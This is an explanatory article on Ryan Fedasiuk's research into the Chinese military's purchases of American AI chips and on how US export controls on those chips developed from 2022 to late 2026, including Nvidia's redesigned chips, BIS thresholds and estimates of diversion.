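# Ryan Fedasiuk on US export controls on AI chips to China

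## Who Ryan Fedasiuk is and how the US chip controls work

Ryan Fedasiuk is an analyst of China and technology at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a right-leaning think tank in Washington. Much of his work concerns how China, and particularly its armed forces, obtains American AI chips, the processors (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence. Since autumn 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful of these chips to China through export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers. The US government has since tightened the controls several times and loosened them more than once.

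### From Chinese military purchasing to the State Department

Fedasiuk earned a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown University, where he also studied Chinese, and first worked on aerospace and nuclear issues at several Washington institutions. He turned to China's military use of AI at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre. His CSET staff page, *Ryan Fedasiuk*, lists his publications from those years. Several are based on purchase records that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, makes public. *Harnessed Lightning* (October 2021), which Fedasiuk wrote with colleagues, examined nearly 350 contracts for AI-related equipment that the PLA and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. *Silicon Twist* (June 2022), also co-written, used thousands of purchase records to trace how the PLA gets its AI chips.

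Fedasiuk also wrote for a wider public. In an op-ed on *Ryan Fedasiuk*, his author page at the defence news site Defense One, he told American technology firms to stop helping Chinese organisations with defence ties, including some not yet on the US blacklist.

From 2022 to 2024 Fedasiuk advised the State Department on relations with China. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal network, credits him with helping to launch the department's Office of China Coordination and serving as the government's main point of contact with the Chinese Embassy. The society usually takes speakers' biographies from the speakers themselves. His page at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, lists his job title as China technology policy adviser and a CSET fellowship as the sponsor. He later took his post at AEI and taught a course at Georgetown on open-source intelligence, which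 involves drawing conclusions from public records.

The first broad chip controls came out on October 7, 2022, around the time Fedasiuk moved into government. The biographies give only the year he joined the State Department, so he may or may not have started there by then. In late August he was still appearing in public, but on other subjects. War on the Rocks' *To defeat autocracy, weaponize transparency* (2022), an article he wrote with Garrett Berntsen, is about open-source intelligence, and ChinaTalk's *Industrial Policy for Biotech?* (2022) is an interview about biotechnology.

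Neither CSET's list of Fedasiuk's work nor the shorter one at CNAS includes a comment on the controls from Fedasiuk's years in government. The next dated item at CNAS is from December 2024, when Iyengar (2024), in *Why the Salt Typhoon Hack Is Freaking Everyone Out*, featured Fedasiuk on a breach of American telephone networks. Emily Weinstein, who worked outside government as a CSET researcher and had written with Fedasiuk for *Foreign Policy*, did discuss the controls in December 2022, two months after their release, in a National Bureau of Asian Research interview, *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on the PRC* (2022). Officials seldom publish their views on current policy, so Fedasiuk's apparent silence is not evidence of support or dissent.

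There is also little reason to credit Fedasiuk with the controls themselves. The Wire China, a magazine that interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials about how the controls originated, traced them largely to other people from CSET, among them Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, who had joined the Biden administration by 2021. President Biden had signed off on the plan by early 2022, some months before *Silicon Twist* appeared, so its publication could not have prompted his decision, though it could have strengthened the case for it.

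### Why AI takes so many chips, and who makes them

An AI model consists of billions of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly as the model works through its data. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and a GPU can do many thousands of these operations at once. One chip would still need centuries to train a leading model and could not hold the whole model in memory, so developers connect thousands of chips and split the work among them. The chips constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links matters as well as the speed of each chip. Every answer a trained model produces takes more computing, and a popular service can keep large numbers of chips busy just answering users.

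A buyer can, within limits, make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. Khan, who helped design the Biden controls, therefore objected in 2025 to the idea of selling China a version of Nvidia's B300 chip with half its normal performance. He told The Wire China that Chinese companies could buy enough of them to close the gap, and that unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

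Two American companies, Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, design most of these chips, but neither manufactures them. The main manufacturer is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). South Korean firms supply much of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC depends on foreign machines, above all those from ASML in the Netherlands. In *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) describe chipmaking as largely a printing business, in which a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer and finer light prints smaller circuits. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light and cost about $250 million each. Fedasiuk and Torres say none has gone to China since 2019, when the Netherlands began to restrict exports, though most Chinese buyers are still allowed to buy the previous generation.

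Huawei designs China's Ascend series of AI chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is the country's leading chip manufacturer. US controls have targeted both companies since the first Trump administration. Despite having these domestic suppliers, China's military, the PLA, relied on American technology and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea for its AI chips, according to a 2022 CSET summary.

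### What the Bureau of Industry and Security does

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules, decides on licences and investigates violations. It gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which describes goods by their technical traits, and an Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled exports without a licence. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments approves changes to the Entity List. For each licence requirement, BIS also announces how it will treat applications. A "presumption of denial" means an applicant should expect a refusal, while case-by-case review means officials weigh each sale.

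BIS can also act on a single company without publishing a rule, and the chip controls began that way. In August 2022 it privately told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export two chips, the A100 and the forthcoming H100, to China. The public learned of this when Nvidia disclosed it in a filing to investors and said up to $400 million of sales were at risk, as Fortune (2022) reported.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, including chips that a Taiwanese factory makes and ships straight to Shanghai. Every advanced chip factory uses some American machinery, so, as Lawfare explains, the October 2022 version of the rule brought every GPU of the controlled kind under US jurisdiction, wherever it was made.

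Enforcement is harder, since it depends on finding out where goods end up. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends officials to check on buyers, and in China they need the government's cooperation. The bureau's press release for the October 2022 rules, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, set a timetable for when a host government stalls. After 60 days without a check, BIS puts the buyer on its Unverified List, and after a further 60-day process it may move the buyer to the Entity List. Sellers also have duties, although a firm's liability depends partly on what it knew. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the case of Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software. In 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty and paid about $213 million in penalties over sales to a Chinese military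 university that had been on the Entity List since 2015.

### Three ways to restrict a sale

Suppose a private hospital in Shanghai orders a hundred H100s to analyse X-rays, and a PLA academy places the same order. An end-user control restricts sales to named or described buyers, such as military units, so it would block only the academy's order. A feature-based control restricts chips by their technical characteristics, whoever the buyer is. It would block both orders because the H100 is too powerful, but either buyer could still get a slower chip unless another rule forbade it. An embargo bans the sale of a whole class of goods to a country, so under an embargo on AI chips, neither buyer could get any AI chips.

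An end-user control costs American companies the least business, but the seller has to know who the buyer is, which can be difficult in China. Chinese policy encourages the military use of civilian technology and, according to the Congressional Research Service, obscures which organisations are military. An Entity List entry also covers only the firms and subsidiaries it names. When Huawei sold its phone business Honor to a government-backed consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list the new company, and Honor went back to buying American technology.

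A feature-based control is much easier for sellers to follow, because they can read the relevant figures off a data sheet. Its weakness is that chip designers know exactly where the line is. Thea Kendler, who oversaw the writing of export rules at BIS under Biden, called drawing that line "a fraught process" in The Wire China, since the technical facts kept changing and the rules had to follow. An embargo would remove the need to identify the right buyers or set the right threshold. But it would also end all sales to China, including those that pose little military risk, and leave the market to Chinese chipmakers.

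The right control depends on its aim. BIS justified the 2022 rules by citing China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. If the only aim is to keep chips from the PLA, an end-user control is the natural tool, provided sellers can tell when the PLA is behind an order. Three weeks before the rules came out, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan stated a wider aim, saying the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Restricting only military buyers could not achieve that, because China's civilian AI companies would keep buying chips. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the second Trump administration's AI plan, dismissed the military rationale as "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". Ball thinks the controls are about economic competition and that the PLA will get the computing it needs either way.

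The first Trump administration had mostly restricted exports to named companies. The October 2022 rules added restrictions for all of China based on a chip's features, along with limits on chipmaking equipment and on any export for a Chinese supercomputer. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* (2022), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the rules "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". Sales to China continued, although the rules had looked like an embargo to some in the industry. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis recalled the surprise that "we're not going to be selling AI chips [to China] at all". Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of the controlled chips with slower links, and its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024.

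### The main US decisions since 2022

- October 2022: BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips bound for China, with a presumption of denial, and restricts chipmaking equipment.
- October 2023: BIS extends the controls to the A800 and H800 and adopts total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes, as its main measure.
- April to August 2025: the Trump administration halts sales of the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, by requiring a licence, then allows them in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds.
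- January 2026: BIS moves licence applications for chips of the H200 class, far more powerful than the H20, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

The last of these deals with remote access, the use of chips in a data centre elsewhere, usually through a rented cloud service. BIS had taken the view since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company could lawfully use chips in Malaysia, for example, that it could not have bought. The Biden administration tried to close this route in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final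 Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the November rule formally rescinds that scheme and narrows the old exemption for cloud services without abolishing it. The licence requirement applies above a total of 12 million TPP, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. It covers any customer with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country on the same US list. The rule therefore depends on both the chip's features, since it covers only advanced chips, and the end user's nationality.

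Congress has been working on its own measures, and in April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a group of export control bills. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) described the Chip Security Act, another measure then before Congress, as an attempt to stop the illegal shipment or diversion of American chips to adversaries, especially China. BIS appears to have made no further major change to the chip rules between the November rule and early December. The rules are still disputed. On December 2, Bennett (2026) reported in *US could face ‘severe’ consequences in China’s ‘relentless’ push for chip dominance* that Wilbur Ross, Commerce Secretary in the first Trump administration, had warned against looser controls, while Nvidia was weighing its access to the Chinese market.

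## 2022: the study of Chinese military chip purchases and its advice

Fedasiuk's early advice on keeping American technology from the PLA relied on blacklists and on companies checking their partners. In December 2020 the Commerce Department added 77 organisations to the Entity List, including five Chinese universities. Fedasiuk defended the decision a few days later in a Defense One op-ed, *US Tech Firms Must Stop Helping China's Defense-Linked Organizations*. CSET had been studying the "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities that train a disproportionate number of engineers for China's defence industry. More than a dozen American technology companies had training programmes with them. IBM, Microsoft, Synopsys, Texas Instruments and other firms had developed courses, trained lecturers and built laboratories at Chinese universities with defence ties. In 2018 and 2019 companies also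 gave semiconductor training to staff at the Seven Sons and at military academies, even though Washington was restricting China's purchases of chipmaking equipment.

Fedasiuk welcomed the new listings but thought they would not be enough. Blacklisting universities had not always stopped American companies from writing papers with them, licensing software to them or training their staff. He wanted companies to investigate their partners themselves, because the government was always catching up. A company can investigate a university named in an agreement much more easily than it can trace the buyer of a chip sold through a distributor.

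Fedasiuk came to that problem through the PLA's own purchase records. In *Harnessed Lightning*, their 2021 study of military AI contracts, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy identified 273 companies that supplied the PLA with AI equipment. Only 8 per cent of them, or about 22, appeared on US export control and sanctions lists, according to CSET. Most of the 273 were private technology firms founded after 2010, and some made a business of buying foreign components and reselling them to sanctioned defence companies. Fedasiuk presented the findings in Politico Magazine, where he argued that access to American technology was partly responsible for China's progress in military AI.

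CSET published *Silicon Twist* in June 2022. Fedasiuk wrote it with Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu, and they searched the purchase records again for the chips themselves.

### From 66,000 records to 97 chips

The records were notices that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published between April and November 2020. According to Fifotech's *AMD, NVIDIA, Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available to Chinese Army, Warns Report*, Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu started with 66,321 notices and kept the 21,088 that dealt with equipment. They searched these for words such as "processor" and "GPU", which left 323 contracts, of which 24 explicitly mentioned AI chips. Only 11 of the 24 gave the number of units, so the total of 97 chips is probably too low even for these contracts.

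Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu counted GPUs, field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) as AI chips. An FPGA has circuits that the buyer can reconfigure, and an ASIC is built for a single kind of task. The American companies Nvidia, Xilinx (now part of AMD), Intel and Microsemi had designed nearly all of the 97 chips. The researchers also looked for orders of high-end AI chips from Chinese designers, including Huawei's HiSilicon, Sugon and Phytium, and found none.

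Seven Chinese intermediary suppliers won the contracts, and none of them was on a US end-user list. Patrick Tucker's Defense One report on the study, *US Chips Are Paving China's Path to AI Superiority*, mistakenly gives 97 as the number of purchase records, when it was the number of chips. The error matters because 97 separate contracts would have been much better evidence of a pattern than 24.

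The Epoch Times' *How the Chinese Military Is Buying American AI Chips* (2022) describes two contracts from the study. In one, from April 2020, the Tianjin company Sitonholy won an order to supply Nvidia's Titan V GPU to the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research institute. Nvidia listed Sitonholy as a partner, and Sitonholy advertised itself as an official distributor whose customers included 80 per cent of the Chinese universities working on AI.

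The other supplier, Beijing Hengsheng Technology, won an order in August 2020 for two kinds of processor, Nvidia's TX1 and Xilinx's Virtex-7. The buyer was a subsidiary of the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state-owned maker of rockets and missiles. Public financial records listed two email addresses for Beijing Hengsheng, and dozens of other Beijing technology consultancies had registered with the same addresses. Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu suspected that it was a front company. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the firms could also have shared addresses because one agent handled their paperwork.

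None of these products was at the leading edge in 2020. The Titan V was a desktop card that Nvidia had launched in 2017 for about $3,000, the TX1 was a small module from 2015 for robots and drones, and the Virtex-7 was a line of FPGAs about a decade old. Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu wrote that only chips at the 12-nanometre generation or below were generally thought suitable for the most advanced AI. The Titan V met that standard, but the TX1 and the Virtex-7 did not. The older parts could still be useful to a military buyer. *Harnessed Lightning* had found the PLA especially interested in navigation and target recognition for autonomous vehicles, and a small module like the TX1 can run a trained model on board a drone, though it can't help much in training a large one.

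### What so small a sample can show

The study's 24 well-documented contracts are good evidence that the Chinese military had a route to American chips, since even one would be enough to establish that. Military organisations openly sought the chips by name, and companies that were not on US blacklists won the contracts.

The public orders cannot show how much the PLA bought. Fifotech notes that the PLA also awarded close to 2,000 classified contracts over roughly the same months. Outsiders cannot tell how many of those were for AI chips. The public orders were tiny by commercial standards. Even at $10,000 each, the 97 chips would have cost under $1 million in total. Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu put the value of all AI chips sold to China in 2021 at between $2.5 billion and $5 billion.

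It is also uncertain whether the chips were delivered. CSET wrote in a short summary of the study that the cases "prove" the PLA uses intermediary suppliers to gain access to American chips, but a contract award proves only that a supplier promised to provide them. The study itself said that the records could not confirm the chips had arrived, although the suppliers seemed well able to deliver them. That assumption is reasonable for an authorised Nvidia distributor but less so for a company with a shared email address.

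The absence of Chinese chips is the finding that most needs caution. It fits earlier CSET research, which found that China imported most of its AI chips. But the PLA could have bought Chinese processors through classified contracts, or inside finished computers that a search for chip orders would miss. Phytium has close ties to the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, so some military users may have been able to get its processors without a public tender. The records support the claim that the PLA wanted American chips, but they are much weaker evidence that it had no alternative. The value of denying it those chips largely depends on whether it had one. CSET has since used a larger set of newer documents, as in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026).

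### The argument against relying on end-user controls

Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu concluded that none of the 97 chips was likely to have needed an export licence from the United States or any other government. The suppliers were not on the Entity List or on Commerce's list of military end users. Most of the purchases were GPUs, which were not controlled at the time. The rule against sales to military users also had a gap, since it did not apply to chips that factories in Taiwan or South Korea made and shipped without sending them through the United States. Most AI chips came from such factories.

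So the sales were probably legal. The three researchers gave several reasons for thinking that the obvious remedy, closing the gaps and blacklisting the seven suppliers, would not be enough.

Chips are hard to track once they leave the factory. They are small and "do not carry an easily observable signature" in transit, according to the study, as quoted by Defense One. Inspectors can't count them in satellite photographs as they can missiles, because a box of processors looks like any other box of electronics. Licensing officers therefore have to rely largely on documents from the seller and the buyer.

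Blacklisting the intermediaries would not help much either, because others could take their place. CSET compared the effort to "whack-a-mole". The 2021 study offers some support for this, since about 250 of the PLA's 273 AI suppliers were not on any US list. A reseller needs little more than a business licence and a source of chips, and Beijing Hengsheng's email addresses suggest that one person might easily register several companies.

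Even if a ban stopped all chip sales to the PLA, the PLA could still benefit from American chips. CSET reports that it often buys finished AI systems from Chinese universities and private companies, which buy American chips themselves. For example, a university might buy a hundred GPUs for its computer science department, train a model to recognise ships in satellite images, and sell the software to the navy. A rule that applies only to military end users would not cover the university's purchase, and the university may not have a military customer in mind when it buys the chips.

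This last step is the strongest part of the argument. It does not depend on the small sample, and better enforcement would not fix the problem it describes, because the university has broken no rule. If a regulator responded by treating every organisation that sells to the PLA as a military end user, the list would eventually include much of China's technology sector, because Chinese policy encourages civilian firms to sell to the PLA.

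The claim that intermediaries were replaceable is less secure. Records from eight months of 2020 show that the PLA had several suppliers, but not what happened when the United States blacklisted one. Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu would have needed to check whether a buyer paid more, waited longer or settled for a worse chip after its supplier was listed. The Sitonholy case also weakens the claim, because Nvidia had a commercial relationship with the company and could have made an end to military sales a condition of supply. If much of the PLA's supply came through authorised distributors, pressure on a few large firms might have reduced it considerably. The problem did persist, however. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* counts at least 23 of Nvidia's named partners that have won bids since 2022 to supply organisations blacklisted for military ties, though not always with Nvidia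 products.

The legal gaps also weaken the case, because the United States had not yet tried a full end-user control on AI chips. Its rule left out chips made abroad, so the study shows only that an incomplete control failed to stop the sales. The prediction that a complete control would also have failed rests mainly on the trade in finished systems.

### The case against an embargo

Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu also rejected, for two reasons, a ban on selling AI chips to anyone in China. Such a ban was an option if the United States could not reliably identify military buyers.

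They expected an embargo to alienate the governments whose help the United States would need, and thought it would be "extremely difficult" to persuade Seoul and Taipei to join. Samsung in South Korea and TSMC in Taiwan made most of the chips that American firms designed. Both governments would have had to ask these large national companies to give up Chinese customers, including many with no military connection.

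The other reason was the cost to American companies. China accounted for about 25 per cent of the world's consumption of AI chips. NicolasR, in *Beware an embargo on AI chips to China, says report*, gives the study's figures for 2021, when AMD drew 25 per cent of its revenue from China, Nvidia 26 per cent and Intel 27 per cent. Chip designers spend heavily on research years before a product earns anything, so a sudden loss of sales could mean weaker chips later and a smaller American lead. Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu warned that a sudden embargo could have "severe and potentially catastrophic" consequences.

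The revenue figures do not support such a strong warning. They cover everything the companies sold in China, including laptop processors and video game cards, which an embargo on AI chips would not have to cover. Intel's total revenue in 2021 was about $79 billion, so its Chinese share was roughly $21 billion. That is at least four times the study's highest estimate of what all companies together earned from selling AI chips to China. Losing $2.5 billion to $5 billion a year would have hurt, and Nvidia more than most, but the industry as a whole could probably have survived it. A stronger argument for the warning was that AI chips were the part of the market that companies expected to grow. The warning was also about a sudden ban, and a gradual one would have given companies time to find other customers.

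To reduce the harm to American companies, the study suggested offering them alternatives to the Chinese market, and it pointed to the subsidies for new factories that Congress was then debating. These would have done little for Nvidia or AMD, which own no chip factories and would have lost customers rather than manufacturing capacity. Fedasiuk supported the subsidies for the sake of the industry but did not expect them to do much about the Chinese military's access to chips. In a July 2022 interview, he said that few of the high-end AI chips would come from the new American plants.

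### Controls on chip features, with allies

Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu proposed instead to control chips by their physical and technical characteristics. Congress would authorise the system and the Commerce Department would design it. As a start, CSET called on the department to publish the list of "emerging and foundational technologies" that the 2018 Export Control Reform Act required, and to include high-end semiconductors. Taiwan and South Korea would need to take part, because the factories were there and, apart from rules on some FPGAs, no other government specifically controlled chip exports to China.

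Authority over chips with particular characteristics would let officials act without first proving a buyer's military connections. In the July interview, Fedasiuk said it would give BIS "much more latitude to act at its own initiative". He found the effect of the proposed measures hard to quantify but expected it to be substantial if governments carried them out thoroughly.

The proposal leaves open what should happen once a chip is on the controlled list. According to Defense One, Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu wanted Commerce to work out with industry which chips mattered most to the PLA, and then to "coordinate with partners to screen intended end-users". On that reading, officials would use a chip's features to choose which sales to examine, but would still decide which to refuse based on the buyer's identity. They would still have to guess where each of Sitonholy's orders would end up, because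 the company supplied both the Academy of Military Sciences and most of the universities working on AI.

Officials could avoid the guesswork by refusing every Chinese buyer of a controlled chip. That amounts to an embargo on the most powerful chips, and it would draw the same objections from allies and companies, on a smaller scale that depends on the threshold. A threshold at the level of Nvidia's A100, roughly where BIS set it in October 2022, would have spared most commercial sales, but it would also have left freely available three chips that appear in the study's contracts: the Titan V, the TX1 and the Virtex-7. To catch those three, the government would have had to restrict ordinary desktop cards and parts for hobby robots. A feature-based control is therefore better suited to slowing the training of large models in China than to stopping the purchases that Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu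 found.

They also needed the allies to be more willing to accept this plan than an embargo. Fedasiuk was optimistic, saying in the interview that South Korea agreed with the United States on many issues and that officials in Taiwan would "probably jump at" a chance to limit Chinese military power. Taiwan had its own reasons to cooperate. CNAS's *Building a Silicon Bulwark* (2022), which argues for aligning American and Taiwanese export controls, describes Taiwanese investigations that spring into more than 100 companies suspected of luring away chip engineers for mainland firms. The investigations show concern about losing expertise to China, but they are not evidence that Taiwan would give up sales there, and Fedasiuk offered no evidence that South Korea would. A narrower request is easier to grant, but how much more willing the allies would be was a matter of judgement.

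Fedasiuk doubted that wider controls would also push China to build its own chips faster, because China was already investing hundreds of billions of dollars in semiconductors. He joked that the effort was already "dialed up to 11". This is a fair point about government money, but it leaves out customers. As long as Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips, they had little reason to buy domestic ones that were slower and harder to program. Controls could give Chinese chipmakers buyers, and therefore revenue and practice, even if the state spent no more.

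The last recommendation was for the government to collect and analyse far more public information in Chinese. Fedasiuk called this "a resource problem" and wanted more Chinese speakers and more specialists studying the defence industry. The best evidence for the recommendation was the study itself, in which three researchers used public records to find seven military suppliers missing from the government's lists. Better information would make end-user controls work faster, even if new suppliers kept appearing, and would help officials choose which chip features to restrict. But this source might not last, because the PLA decides what it publishes and could withhold notices of chip purchases once it saw Washington using them to write blacklists.

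### Whether to restrict the chips at all

In the study's executive summary, published by CSET, Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu called the question of whether the United States should try to manage the PLA's access to chips "a contentious issue" with "too many unknown variables to answer confidently". The short summary is firmer and includes recommendations for Congress and the Commerce Department, though it also describes a trade-off. Both countries gain from the chip trade, and American companies spend part of their gains on developing better chips. But China's armed forces may gain military power relative to America's, which could outweigh the economic benefit to the United States.

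To weigh one against the other, officials would have to know how much better the PLA's systems became with American chips than with the next best ones it could get. The contracts did not include this information. For example, the Academy of Military Sciences ordered Titan V cards in April 2020, but the published details do not show what its researchers did with them or whether a slower card would have worked as well.

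## October 2022 to 2026: what happened to the gaps the study described

The October 2022 rules closed two gaps by restricting AI chips according to their technical features, as Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu had recommended in June, and by covering chips that factories in Taiwan and South Korea shipped directly to China. *Silicon Twist* did not prompt the decision, because Biden had made it before the paper appeared. The law firm Wilson Sonsini called the rules "long-awaited" five days after their release, in *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022).

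### How Nvidia designed around the limits

The 2022 rule's new control covered a chip only if it reached two limits. The first was a computing power score of 4,800. The score is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by length makes chips comparable, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The second limit was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips.

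According to Nvidia's specifications, the A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit, and its links run at exactly 600 GB/s. BIS seems to have based the limits on this chip. The agency's August 2022 letter to Nvidia had also covered any future chip that roughly matched the A100 on both measures.

Nvidia then cut the link speed to 400 GB/s, left the computing power unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. The A800 still scored 4,992, but its link speed was below the second limit, so it needed no licence. The H800 was a similarly modified version of the much more powerful H100. Slower links hardly affect a buyer with a few chips, and a skilled developer can partly make up for them in software. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

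BIS removed the link-speed test in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. BIS also added a measure called performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from avoiding the limit by selling several small, powerful chips in place of a large one. Chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more came under the controls if their density was at least 1.6, and those with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 if it was at least 3.2.

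The H20 fell just under these limits. It does 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, and its density is about 2.9. But its memory is faster than the H100's. A model answering users spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory, so the H20 was better at this work than would be expected from its TPP. The 2023 limits did not restrict memory speed. When the Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, its letter to Nvidia also covered other chips with the same memory or link speed.

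The table applies both sets of limits to the server versions of Nvidia's chips, using the company's specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Memory (GB/s) | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | over | over |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | under | over |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | over | over |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | under | over |
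| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | under | under |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | over | over |

BIS closed each gap, but only after Nvidia had sold the redesigned chip for about a year. Even the stricter 2023 limits would not have stopped the best-documented purchase in the 2022 study, the Academy of Military Sciences' order for the Titan V. That chip has a TPP of about 1,760 and a density of just over 2, which puts it below the limits.

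### What the PLA has asked for since

In April 2026 Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick of CSET published early results from a much larger set of purchase records, thousands of AI-related documents that the PLA had published over the previous three years. They found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. The 2022 study had found 24 contracts from eight months of 2020, but the two counts are not directly comparable because a contract names a winning supplier and a request only describes what a buyer wants. The new records therefore show that demand continued under the controls, but they do not show that anyone met it.

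Some of the requests were for chips that suppliers could not lawfully export to China without a licence. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. BIS had restricted the H100 since before its release, so the laboratory presumably thought some supplier could still get it. In July 2024 a unit asked for supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide Nvidia's V100 or A100. That request is weaker evidence because the V100, a 2017 chip with a TPP of about 2,000, is below the limits.

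McFaul and Bresnick also found many documents that required domestic technology, whereas the 2022 study had found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. The PLA therefore now has some alternative to Nvidia, though the documents do not show how good it is or how much of either country's hardware the PLA uses. At least some PLA units evidently want American chips, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them for security reasons.

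The new records give more support to the study's argument about finished systems. PLA units have asked for software that uses DeepSeek models to translate documents, analyse flight paths and command groups of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training system that worked with DeepSeek and could carry out "intelligent attack". Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a military contractor does not need to buy them, though it still needs chips to run them. The laboratory that asked for the sixteen H100s planned to use them with DeepSeek and Alibaba models.

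BIS also tried to make blacklisting more effective. In September 2025 it extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the change from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026. Such a rule makes it harder for a listed company to buy through its subsidiaries, but it doesn't cover independent resellers, which were the study's main concern.

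### How many restricted chips reach China

The consultancy SemiAnalysis has published one of the largest recent estimates of diversion, the movement of restricted chips to China through other countries or buyers. In *No Red Flags* (2026), Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips have been diverted, measured by the electricity they need. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips. They find at least about $11 billion worth of diverted chips in public trade statistics for 2026 alone.

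The trade figure relies on China reporting far more imports of Taiwanese servers than Taiwan reports sending there. The figures differ because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where they go first. Some of the difference is legal trade in ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues attribute much of the rest to AI chips because the average price is so high. This inference is reasonable but indirect, since they cannot see what is inside each machine. The larger estimate also draws on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to clients. The exact numbers are uncertain, but even a tenth of the larger estimate would be tens of thousands of chips.

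Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu had warned that chips are hard to follow once they leave the factory, and they still are four years later. The best public estimates come from gaps in trade statistics rather than from tracking shipments. However, the manufacturer may have more influence over its customers than the study allowed. In early November 2026 Nvidia reportedly told cloud companies that at least 51 per cent of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A provider could still earn almost half its revenue from Chinese customers, but Nvidia can refuse to supply a company without proving that it broke the law.

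### Chinese companies outside China

The 2022 study was mainly about suppliers inside China. Chinese companies can also use American chips abroad, in data centres their subsidiaries own or by renting them from another company.

On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance that selling high-end AI chips to the subsidiaries, even subsidiaries outside China, requires a licence. Companies that had already bought chips without one could keep running them until further notice. In *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank that wants stronger controls, calls the guidance an admission that Commerce failed to enforce its export controls. Burnham traces the licence requirement to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. When Commerce stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025,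 it did not make clear whether the requirement still applied, and Burnham thinks American firms may have sold large numbers of chips in the meantime.

The requirement is probably older than that. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that the October 2023 rule already covered Chinese-owned buyers anywhere in the world. BIS also wrote in January 2026 that it "maintains" a presumption of denial for such buyers. So the legal duty may never have lapsed, although companies had reason to be confused about it. Burnham's complaint about enforcement still has merit, because the guidance gave chipmakers no new duty to check who was behind an order.

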